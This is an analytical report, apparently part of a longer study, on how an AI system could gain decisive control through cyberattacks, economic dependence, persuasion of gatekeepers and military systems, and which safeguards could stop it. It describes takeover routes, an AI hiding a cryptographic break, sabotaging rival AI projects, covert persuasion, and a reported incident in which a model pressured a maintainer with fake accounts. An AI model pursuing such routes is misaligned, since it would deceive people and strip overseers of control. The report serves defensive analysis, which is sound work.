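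Evidence from outside the laboratory is still limited. In September 2026, Martin reported that software makers were issuing fixes at a record rate, but that cyberattacks had not yet risen to match. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, nevertheless expected attacks to grow, because defenders cannot use AI as freely as attackers can. Lohn makes similar arguments about reliability and bureaucracy. By November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). None of them exploited a new kind of weakness. The attackers were people using AI to work faster and more cheaply, so their success is better evidence of poor basic security than of what AI could do to a well-defended network.

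### Finding and repairing flaws first

Defenders can use the same AI to find flaws before attackers do. When Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software, in a programme called Project Glasswing. This gave them a head start over attackers who lacked a comparable model.

The head start was short, because on June 9 Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Models that anyone can download are also catching up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* describes an AISI analysis that found they trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months previously. Users can easily bypass the safeguards on downloadable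 models because no company controls access to them. But AISI cautions that the figures do not predict whether these models will match more recent jumps in ability as quickly.

A few months may be long enough to fix widely used software, but the owners of each machine also have to install the fix, which Lohn says often takes much longer than necessary. Some delay is reasonable because updates can cause damage themselves, as when a faulty security update grounded airlines in 2024. AI could help by testing updates first and by working through an organisation's long backlog of fixes. Hardware flaws can be difficult to fix.

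Old infrastructure is the hardest to protect, because the systems that control power stations, water treatment and factories have to keep running and many can't be updated within days. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Attacks on OT*, a consultancy's blog post, argues that the owners of such systems should focus on reducing their exposure to the internet, since that is the part of the timetable they control. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that AI-powered attacks will threaten British critical infrastructure within two years. The agency blames years of "tech on the cheap" for organisations' longstanding weaknesses, so AI could be finding flaws faster than organisations can afford to fix them.

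### Separation and manual fallback

Some defences work even if nobody finds the flaw. Separating a control system from the internet makes it harder to reach, and dividing a network into parts can keep an intruder from moving between them. Lohn notes that connecting nuclear weapons to the open internet would be convenient, but that defenders refuse because the risk is too great. They accept a less useful system to limit the damage. In an emergency, people could go further and shut down whole networks, though this would be much more disruptive.

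Manual fallbacks also limit what an AI system could gain from cyber intrusion. If an attacker disables a town's water system computers, staff who can run the system by hand can keep supplying water. Officials can still count paper ballots after an attack on election computers, and secure backups let organisations restore lost data. These measures would make it harder for an AI system to use its access as leverage, because people could refuse its demands and carry on.

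Automation can remove the protection that manual control provides. Lohn gives the example of self-driving vehicles without steering wheels, which nobody could drive by hand after an attack. Even where manual controls remain, people may forget how to use them. A company that replaces its operators with AI may save money every day while making a rare disaster much worse, and it will usually notice the savings before it notices the added risk.

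Engineers can also prove mathematically that some software does what its designers specified. Even a superintelligence could not then break the software directly, though it might attack the assumptions behind the proof, such as the reliability of the hardware. Lohn sees this as a way to reduce what defenders have to protect. How much of the world's infrastructure could meet this standard is a question for security engineering, which researchers at RAND have studied.

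### When cryptography needs replacing

Cryptography protects data and lets computers check who they are communicating with, but it may not permanently limit what attackers can do. Lohn points out that most encryption in use is not provably secure. Experts rely on it because they believe certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, and a better method for solving one of them could make the encryption that depends on it unsafe.

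In November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on results an internal Claude model had found in lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Governments are moving to it because quantum computers could break much of the older cryptography. According to The Record's *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (December 2026), three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems and one describes a new attack.

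The attack is a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time. The number of steps grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size, but much more slowly than exponentially. For a problem of size 1,024, an exponential method might take 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, while a typical quasi-polynomial one might take 2¹⁰⁰. Since 2¹⁰⁰ is still enormous, an attack can be a major theoretical advance without being practical.

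A panel of cryptographers concluded in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (November 2026) that the attack does not break ML-KEM or ML-DSA, the main American lattice-based standards. The panel expected the attack to improve but still advised organisations to keep moving to cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. The American standards agency NIST said on December 3 that it remained confident in its standards.

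In the same week, American officials urged organisations to switch faster because of separate, unpublished discoveries about cryptography already in use. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (December 2026) reports that the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Outsiders cannot yet judge how serious the discoveries are. But organisations that had planned a gradual replacement now have less time. Those that don't know where they use the affected cryptography will have to find out before they can replace it.

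Replacing cryptography also cannot protect encrypted messages that someone has already copied. Anthropic published the lattice results its model had found, which gave defenders a public warning. But a misaligned AI system that discovered a practical attack would have good reason to keep it secret, so organisations may need to prepare to change their cryptography quickly before anyone has demonstrated an attack.

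## Could an AI system gain control through economic power and dependence?

Writers describe two ways in which ordinary economic activity could give AI systems power. First, AI systems might acquire their own money, computing power and paid human help. They would have to hide stolen money, but may be able to spend earned money openly. Second, companies and governments might hand over so much work to AI that they could no longer function without it. Both can happen at once, but a defence against one may do nothing about the other. For example, freezing an AI system's bank account doesn't help a hospital that can't treat patients without that system.

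### Money, computers and paid help

To build up economic power, an AI system would need an income, perhaps from selling work, trading or running a business. It would also have to keep the money where its developers could not take it. Legal scholars have argued that American law already lets a company act on an AI system's decisions with no person in charge, though banks and customers might refuse to deal with such a company. The system could use the money to rent computers and run more copies of itself, which could earn more. It could also pay people for physical work, and many of them would not need to know they were working for an AI.

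The best evidence on whether AI systems could earn an income comes from *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), which tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, mostly as freelancers, in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project had taken 11.5 hours and cost $200. The agent receives the client's brief and files and has to produce the finished work. Human evaluators then judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the professional's.

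In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In July 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded on 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The testers had added a second AI agent to inspect the work as a demanding client might and send it back for correction. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, compared with 21.3% for the next best model in the comparison, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

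This kind of work may have become profitable for AI agents between July and November. The projects are worth an average of about $600 each, and in July the testers let Claude Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each. Suppose an agent always spends the full $150 and is paid only when the client accepts the result. It would then earn about $97 per project at a success rate of 16.1%, which is a loss, and about $248 at 41.3%, which is a profit. This assumes that the agent succeeds as often on expensive projects as on cheap ones, and that prices stay the same. Prices would probably fall, because anyone else could run the same model and charge less.

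Running a business also takes abilities that the index does not measure. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that involved dealing with people, physical work or a long wait for results. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the best model scored 65% on average on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in a later round, including Claude Fable 5.2, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. AI systems can also misjudge AI work. When the index's testers tried using AI evaluators in July, the evaluators overestimated GPT-5.5's success rate almost threefold. If such a system ran a business, it might fail to identify which products were good enough to sell.

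Even a rich AI system could lose its wealth quickly. Bank balances, shares and contracts have value only while banks and courts honour them, and a government that discovered the real owner could freeze the accounts. Money alone is therefore an unlikely path to a decisive strategic advantage, though it could pay for other routes. An AI system would have more leverage if it controlled something people could not do without, because people would then hurt themselves by taking that control away.

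### How dependence builds up

In the gradual scenario that Sotala described in 2016, companies automate work because machines are cheaper, faster or less prone to mistakes. Older AI often needed a major redesign for each new task. A system that can learn many kinds of task needs much less redesign, so each further job becomes easier to automate. The remaining jobs are those that need adaptability. As these make up a growing share of the economy, companies have more reason to develop AI that can do them, and then to put it in charge.

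MIRI's *Takeover Not Required*, part of an essay series presenting individual authors' views, argues that an AI system able to threaten humanity would probably already be running much of the economy. Its reasoning is that organisations use the most capable AI they can get, which is also the AI most likely to be dangerous.

In the essay's hypothetical example, two investment firms have equally good trading AI. One employs a team to study each recommendation before acting on it. The other follows the recommendations blindly, makes hundreds or thousands more trades a day, and earns far more. If AI reliably trades better than people, firms that insist on understanding its decisions will lose to those that don't.

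This example leaves out the cost of mistakes. In 2012, the trading company Knight Capital lost $440 million because of faulty trading software. A firm can also limit how much its AI may lose without studying every trade, and a regulator can require both firms to do so. These measures catch sudden, visible losses, but they would help much less against an AI system that made good money for years while its owners forgot how to trade.

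Once an organisation relies on AI, removing it does harm. In another of MIRI's examples, a hospital that used to save a hundred lives a week adopts AI and saves two hundred. Going back would let a hundred more patients die every week, even though nobody considered the old hospital a scandal. Each better system increases the harm that switching it off would do.

People have resisted interruptions much smaller than shutting down an AI system the economy depends on. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the American government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and the country settled for a minute of voluntarily dimmed lights. People would accept more disruption to escape a real danger than to pay tribute to someone, but they would first have to agree that the danger was real, and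 the AI system might still be working well when they had to decide.

### Does an AI system have to want control?

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose their influence without any sudden jump in AI's abilities. As Jedlička (2026) summarises the process in *Why do we need social singularity?*, AI replaces people as workers and economic decision-makers, AI-generated content changes how culture develops, and government becomes efficient but no longer gives citizens a real say. The argument is that institutions serve people partly because they need them, so a government that no longer depended on its citizens' labour, or on human soldiers and officials, would have less reason to listen to them.

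This could happen without any AI system intending it. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked while the owners competed with each other and everyone else became less important. People could then be unable to regain control, even though this would not be a takeover attempt under this report's definition, and perhaps no AI system would ever hold a decisive strategic advantage.

In Sotala's scenario and the MIRI essay, the AI system needs harmful goals only at a later stage. People hand over the work for their own reasons, so the system needs no plan for gaining its position, and the catastrophe comes if it stops cooperating once it runs something vital. By contrast, an AI system that secretly builds up money for itself must already have a goal that its owners did not give it. The same is true of the strategic adviser in another scenario by Sotala, which can use everything Google owns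 without owning anything itself. It nudges Google into increasingly questionable ways of gaining power and writes code that subtly sabotages other companies' AI projects.

Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have, or could get, enough resources and permissions to cause loss of control once something goes wrong, whether through misalignment or a malfunction. Because a malfunction could be enough, solving alignment would not make this state safe, and searching AI systems for hidden motives would not reveal all of the danger.

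Jedlička doubts that people would give up their influence with so little resistance. In Jedlička's view, *Gradual Disempowerment* includes feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down. Resistance from unions, voters, rival elites and people who dislike a technology could stop the process, reverse it or turn it into open conflict. People might even react to what they expect AI to do before it does it, as when customers who fear that a bank will fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail.

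This is a strong objection to the idea of a smooth, unopposed decline, but it is weaker evidence that people would keep control, because resistance can fail. A country that restricts AI may fall behind one that does not, and a movement that wins an election still needs people who can run the power stations without AI. Timing matters a great deal, because workers can strike effectively while their employers need them, but not after AI has replaced them.

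### Could people copy a misaligned AI's strategy?

People would be better placed if they had trustworthy AI of their own. Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) describes the hopeful assumption that for any strategy a misaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of people of similar size could use an analogous one to gain a similar amount of "flexible influence", meaning things like money and computing power that are useful for almost any goal. For example, if a misaligned AI can get rich by building factories, people can have their own AI build factories too. Under this assumption, people who started with 99% of the world's resources could expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

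Christiano presented this as an assumption for the sake of argument, and it could fail in several ways. In a comment on the post, Wei Dai objected that people make mistakes that an ideal strategist would not. An AI that defers to its owner will repeat those mistakes, and a misaligned AI can exploit them. A strategy may also be too subtle for people to understand and knowingly copy. Christiano replied that owners would not need to choose the strategy, because they could tell their AI to make money and ensure that they stayed in control of it. This works only if the AI can be trusted with such a broad instruction.

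Christiano also worried that people would give their resources to a misaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. Dependence builds up through such choices, whereas the assumption is about what people could do.

Some goals are also easier to pursue than others. A company can check whether an AI made a profit much more easily than whether it served everyone's long-term interests, so developers may get better at building AI that pursues profit. Unlike people, a misaligned AI might not need a planet with breathable air or have to spend resources on staying alive. And the victims of a surprise attack may have no chance to copy it.

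Even if people can copy a misaligned AI's strategy, doing so may not be worthwhile. Suppose, using invented numbers, that either side can start a conflict. The side that starts it has a 60% chance of winning, and otherwise everything is destroyed. If nobody starts one, each side has a 50% chance of ending up in control. An AI that cares only about winning will start the conflict, since 60% is better than 50%. Suppose people value being in control at 1, living peacefully under the AI at 0.7 and destruction at 0. Starting the conflict themselves is worth 0.6 to them, waiting for the AI to start it is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, and giving in immediately is worth 0.7. People therefore give in, even though they have the same options as the AI, because they care more about avoiding destruction.

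The assumption also doesn't cover how influence is divided among people. If a few companies own all the trustworthy AI, they might match a misaligned system while everyone else still loses power.

### How much have people handed over?

Many organisations could probably still manage without AI. MIRI's essay says some institutions would not immediately notice if all AI went offline, although this is becoming less true. Hong and colleagues also observe that AI's effect on the economy seems to be growing more slowly than its scores on standard tests. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, which reports research with the freelance platform Upwork, found that the work clients pay freelancers for is changing, but that AI-related projects tend to have larger budgets and take more hours.

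AI companies have gone much further in relying on AI. By September 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of Anthropic's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If Anthropic had to stop using Claude, its engineers would have to maintain a great deal of software they did not write.

In November 2026, AI leaders argued publicly about how much authority people should hand to AI. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand authority to superintelligent systems, and think that in many cases it should. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that once AI is safer than people, refusing to let it decide leads to avoidable deaths. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had spoken of turning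 "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but had also said that people should stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, rejected any "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said people should have agency over the future.

Amodei replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to democratic processes. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, interprets the reply as separating the question of whether AI should govern people from whether it should do more of their work and make more of their decisions. The distinction is reasonable, but it becomes hard to maintain as AI takes on more tasks. A country could hand over thousands of tasks, such as approving loans, scheduling power stations and drafting regulations,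 without ever deciding that AI should govern it.

The argument also partly supports Jedlička. Mills reports that some AI leaders fear a growing public backlash. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said that God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

### Defences and the pressure against them

Identity checks could let banks, cloud companies and employers know when they are dealing with an AI agent and which person is responsible for it. This would make it harder for an AI system to build up wealth secretly, since it would need accounts and rented computers. The checks would not help against an AI system that a company had knowingly put in charge. They also slow down sales, and a platform that asks for more proof than its rivals will lose customers to them. Banks verify their customers because the law requires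 all of them to, and checks on AI agents would probably need similar rules.

Governments could also limit what AI systems may own or sign, for example by requiring a named person to approve every large contract. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an AI system only the permissions it needs for its task, but they expect economic and strategic pressure to widen those permissions over time. A company whose AI has to wait for a signature will complete fewer deals, so managers will be tempted to approve contracts without much thought. Someone who approves 1,000 contracts in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. A limit on the total that an AI system can commit in a day might work better under this pressure, because it doesn't depend on anyone reading each contract carefully.

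Competition between suppliers reduces the leverage of any one AI system, because its customers can leave. MIRI's essay notes that AI is making it easier to switch by doing the tedious work of converting old data and software. But customers who switch still depend on AI, and the competing models may share the same faults. Using a weaker model alongside the best one can also mean getting less done. On the Remote Labor Index, the best model scores 41.3% and the second-best 21.3%, so a company would get about half as many acceptable projects from the second-best. Companies that care mostly about performance will tend to choose the same supplier.

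Keeping the ability to work without AI is the most direct defence against dependence, and it helps whether the AI system is hostile, broken or unavailable. An organisation needs staff who still practise doing the work themselves, and records those staff can understand. It can operate at a reduced level without AI. For example, a hospital might keep its emergency department open and postpone everything else.

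As with manual controls, a company saves money by giving this ability up, and can then charge less than one that keeps it. Much of the harm from a failure would also fall on other people, so each company has too little reason to prepare. Regulators could require every provider of an essential service to keep a fallback, as many already require hospitals to have backup generators. They would also have to make providers rehearse, because an organisation that has never switched its AI off can't be sure it would cope. A rehearsal could itself harm patients if the AI is much better than the staff, so a hospital might have to test one department at a time.

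## How much could an AI system gain by persuasion?

An AI system could win over a few people with critical access, such as engineers who can release it or officials who can give it authority. It could also try to shift the opinion of a whole population. Persuading a single engineer might be enough to free the system, while changing a country's policy usually means reaching millions of people and keeping their support.

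Most takeover stories depend on persuading only a few people. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 has to win the trust of officials and military commanders, and Sotala's strategic adviser only has to influence one company. Karnofsky expects AI systems to need some human allies. But *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* specifies that "defeat" does not mean subtle manipulation, so its argument would hold even if AI were bad at changing public opinion.

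Other writers worry more about whole populations. *Risks from AI persuasion* describes persuasion as a natural and profitable use of AI that is hard to align. The essay considers a future in which people solve alignment in a narrow sense, but persuasive AI still damages their ability to work out what they value. *Gradual Disempowerment* also describes a slow change in culture. Bostrom's "social manipulation" is broad enough to cover both kinds of persuasion.

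### What one conversation can do

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI models with several kinds of human persuader in four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. Nobody told them which they were talking to. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

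The human experts were 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching, in which they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

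| Human persuaders | Average shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey participants | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI seems to have won by writing more and replying faster. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Conversations with more factual claims moved opinion further, and false claims worked about as well as true ones. Participants mostly could not tell when their partner was making things up.

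In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to canvassers from a company that had raised money for the charity for years gave about 7 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months. An AI system that needs lasting public support would therefore have to keep persuading people, whereas one that needs someone to open a door only has to persuade them once.

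### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

Participants in those experiments had agreed to discuss a particular topic. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could covertly change people's minds while they used it for their own purposes.

Researchers built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three American states, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants had a version instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever it could do so without arousing suspicion. The rest had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

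The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point in a hypothetical vote, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out zero effect, but a more sensitive measure combining three questions detected a small shift of 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the open conversation's effect.

One reason is that the subject rarely came up. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week and added features that encouraged them to talk about economics, but 40% still never saw the chatbot mention universal basic income. This doesn't explain everything. Participants whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings later had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions changed no more. The covert arguments were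 also short, typically 54 words about the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Participants who used the covert version were slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues argue that pushing harder would make covert persuasion more effective but also easier to detect. They deliberately kept their chatbot restrained, so a determined company or AI system might achieve more. But they chose an issue on which few Americans hold firm views, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues.

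AI can be persuasive despite the weak result. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in experiments with 19,145 people that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. The difficulty is getting people to talk to the models. A 1-point shift could still decide a close election, but the winner would then have to serve the AI system's goals, and keep doing so.

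Unlike these voters, an official who asks an AI system for advice every day raises the subject, wants a full answer and may act on it. The open conversations are therefore probably a better guide to how well an AI system could persuade people with critical access. Expertise may not protect such people much, because AI's lead over human persuaders in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue.

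### Money, threats, impersonation and attachment

In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), Mulligan, a former CIA officer, lists the classic motives for becoming a spy: money, ideology, compromise (being open to blackmail) and ego. Neither experiment tested bribery or threats. The participants had at most a few pounds at stake, and none risked a job or a prison sentence by agreeing with the AI.

It is hard to say whether survey results on persuasion overstate or understate an AI system's ability to get people to commit serious crimes for it. Bribes or threats could sway people whom no argument would. But a person asked to commit a serious crime has much more reason to refuse than someone discussing a policy in a survey, and a bribe or threat is an obvious sign that something is wrong.

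Impersonation is different because it doesn't have to change anyone's mind. An engineer who believes an instruction came from the head of the company may follow it without feeling any pressure. Mulligan points out that scammers have already defrauded sophisticated businesses using deepfakes, which are realistic AI-generated imitations of people's voices or faces. AI systems may also deceive people without anyone asking them to. In the July 2026 incident, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer.

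The experiments also provide little evidence about long-term personal attachment. Hackenburg and colleagues studied conversations between strangers. Participants in Velez and colleagues' study used a chatbot for about twelve weeks, but mostly for everyday tasks, and their trust in it rose only from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale in the first month. Someone who had confided in an AI companion for years might react very differently to a request from it.

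### The AI-box experiments

People were arguing about whether a superintelligence could talk its way out of confinement long before any AI could hold a good conversation. In 2002, Yudkowsky tried to settle the question with two role-playing games. He played an AI confined to a computer, and the gatekeeper in each game was someone who doubted that any AI could persuade them to release it. They talked by text for at least two hours. Both gatekeepers let the AI out, although they would have received $10 in the first game and $20 in the second for refusing.

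Yudkowsky later played three more games for much larger stakes, winning one and losing two. Another player, known as Tuxedage, accepted two paid challenges to test whether an earlier win had been luck, and lost both.

Some of the rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game help the AI player. There is only one gatekeeper, who has to keep talking and can't consult anyone. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs, so a gatekeeper who asks for a cure for cancer has to accept that the cure works. Other rules make the task harder for the AI player, who can't use real bribes or threats and doesn't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words.

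These games are weak evidence either way. The wins show that a person who has firmly decided to refuse can sometimes change their mind in a game where giving in endangers nobody. In the first two games, giving in also cost the gatekeeper no more than $20. The losses reveal little about what a superintelligence could do, because the player who failed was human. There were only a handful of games, and the players kept their conversations secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the gatekeepers. Yudkowsky described the results as "strictly anecdotal evidence".

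A real organisation would not have to leave the decision to one isolated person. Yudkowsky suggested a version with a committee of gatekeepers who could report their conversations to each other, but left it for others to try.

### Requiring several people to agree

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, two RAND researchers, argue in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable* that safeguards could work even against a superintelligence. They treat people as "side channels", meaning ways around a security system. In their view, persuasion is never certain to work, and an AI system that relies on it risks detection. Organisations can make persuasion harder by requiring several people to approve an action, or by dividing a secret such as a password so that no single person has all of it. They offer this as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it against a superintelligence.

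Suppose an action needs three people's approval, and an AI system has a 30% chance of persuading each of them, independently of the others. (These figures are invented.) The chance that it persuades all three is 0.3³, or 2.7%.

This protection weakens if the system can keep trying. Suppose 50 separate groups of three could each approve the action, perhaps because 50 companies run suitable data centres. If nobody reports the failed attempts, the chance that at least one group agrees is 1 − 0.973⁵⁰, or about 75%.

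Now suppose that half of the people who refuse also report the attempt, and that one report is enough for defenders to warn everyone and stop further attempts. Each person then has a 35% chance of reporting, so the chance that nobody in a group of three reports is 0.65³, or about 27%. This includes the 2.7% of cases in which all three agree, so the system gets to try another group about 25% of the time. Its overall chance of success is 0.027 ÷ (1 − 0.248), or about 4%.

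| Arrangement | Chance that at least one of 50 groups agrees |
|---|---|
| Three approvers, no reports | 75% |
| Four approvers, no reports | 33% |
| Three approvers, each half as easy to persuade, no reports | 16% |
| Three approvers, one refusal in ten reported | 12% |
| Three approvers, half of refusals reported | 4% |

Reporting can therefore matter as much as refusal. In this example, having people report one in ten refusals helps slightly more than making every approver half as easy to persuade.

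The calculation assumes that the system approaches one group at a time. If it approached all 50 at once, the first report might arrive too late. A compulsory delay between approval and action would give defenders time to cancel an approval after hearing from another group.

A delay would do less to help people reconsider. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot presented a favourable view of social media to people who had agreed to discuss it. Its effect fell from 0.168 standard deviations to 0.101 over three weeks, so more than half remained. A pause of a day or two would probably leave most approvers as convinced as before.

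### When approvers share a source of information

Three approvers are not independent if they all read the same report. Suppose the AI system has a 20% chance of corrupting a source that all three rely on. If it succeeds, each has a 90% chance of approving the action, and if it fails, each has a 15% chance. Each approver then has a 30% chance of approving, since 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.3. But the chance that all three approve is 0.2 × 0.9³ + 0.8 × 0.15³, or about 15%, more than five times the 2.7% (0.3³) it would be if they were independent. If all three did whatever the source recommended, having three approvers would be no better than having one.

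Reporting also helps less here, because people who believe false information see nothing to report. The arms race in *AI 2027* is an extreme example, because each side's build-up seems to confirm what the other side's AI predicted. Nobody in the story has an adviser independent of the AI systems.

An organisation could reduce this problem by giving one approver the original evidence instead of an AI-written summary, and by having approvers record their decisions before discussing them. Using different AI models to advise different approvers might also help, but much less if the models have similar faults. Approvers can also leave the evidence unchecked because each assumes the others have checked it.

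### Protecting approvers and the public

Joint approval is too slow for everyday decisions. It makes most sense for rare actions that would be hard to reverse, such as giving an AI system control of weapons or removing restrictions on where it can run. It doesn't help if an AI system can achieve its goals through actions that don't need approval.

Hackenburg and colleagues' results suggest that an organisation could also reduce the danger by limiting how much an AI system may write to an approver and how quickly, since AI lost its lead when it had to write like a person. Some danger would remain, because the AI would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The limit would also make the AI less useful, because approvers often need long, detailed answers.

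The best defence against impersonation is to confirm an instruction through a second channel. An engineer who receives a video call from the head of the company could call back on a known number or go and ask in person. Mulligan thinks people should trust electronic messages less by default and rely more on meeting in person. That is easy within one building, but a company with offices on several continents would have to decide which instructions are worth the delay.

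Reporting depends on whether people feel safe doing it. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) recommends disclosure channels and whistleblower protections for staff at AI developers. The people with the most to report may be those who have already done something wrong, such as accepting money or sharing a password. If admitting this would get them dismissed, an AI system could blackmail them into doing something else wrong. Leniency for early confession would weaken that threat, though it might also make people a little less careful.

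A report is also useless if nobody acts on it, as with the warning about Agent-4 in *AI 2027*. Staff therefore need a way to reach someone outside the group that made the decision, such as a regulator or an independent board.

Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits to protect the wider public. Covert persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so auditors can ask the same questions repeatedly and look for a new slant in the answers. Audits should work well against a change that affects millions of users, but they would be much less likely to catch an AI system that answered auditors normally and misled one official. A better safeguard for people with critical access would be to record their conversations with AI and have someone else review them.

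People also need a separate way to check what an AI tells them, since participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were bad at spotting false claims. Statistics offices, courts, news organisations and scientific bodies can serve as that check only if they verify facts without relying on the same AI systems. In an emergency, the public would have to know which official instructions were real. Mulligan expects an out-of-control AI to compromise phones and email, so before any emergency governments would need to set up other ways of communicating and tell people about them.

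## What could military systems and weapons add?

Bostrom's definition requires complete world domination, so an advantage is decisive only if it holds against armed states. An AI system with a fortune, access to thousands of networks and the trust of many officials could still lose everything if a government sent soldiers to its data centres. Nine countries also have nuclear weapons. The system would have to defeat states' armed forces, gain command of them, or deter their governments from using them.

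Writers describe three ways an AI system might gain a decisive strategic advantage through military means. It could misuse military systems that AI already helps to run, invent new weapons through very fast research, or threaten so much harm that governments obey.

### Taking over existing forces

An AI system could acquire military power by gaining command of an existing army instead of building its own. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, organisations may delegate more authority to AI as it becomes more effective, especially in military settings, where commanders fear falling behind less hesitant rivals. In the *AI 2027* scenario, an AI system called Agent-5 gets its weapons through this kind of delegation.

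How much power an AI system would gain from a military job depends on the job. A system that schedules deliveries could leave an army without fuel, but could not order it to attack. One that flies aircraft could do more, though people still load, repair and refuel most weapons, and could stop doing so once they realised what was happening. An AI adviser with no weapons might be more dangerous than either if commanders relied on it for information about what the enemy was doing.

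The book chapter *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* focuses on two dangers, swarms of autonomous weapons and the use of AI in or around nuclear weapons and their command systems. It discusses what might limit the use of swarms, and describes six ways AI could make nuclear escalation more likely. But a nuclear war would not put an AI system in charge, and would probably destroy much of the infrastructure it runs on. The nuclear danger therefore fits Sotala's concept of a major strategic advantage better than Bostrom's concept of a decisive strategic advantage.

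### Could a short lead become military dominance?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead in AI could become a decisive military advantage. AI would first take over AI research and speed it up so much that a lead of a few months could be the difference between roughly human-level systems and far superhuman ones. The leader would then use the better systems to develop weapons. In passages quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he expects the resulting advantage to be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents", partly because robot factories could make thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

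*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two levels of military advantage. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could subdue its adversaries but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might gain this dominance from advanced drones, a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's infrastructure, or devices that damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. With a "strategic monopoly", a state could also prevent nuclear retaliation, for example by locating every missile submarine or shooting down every missile. Only a strategic monopoly would meet Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage.

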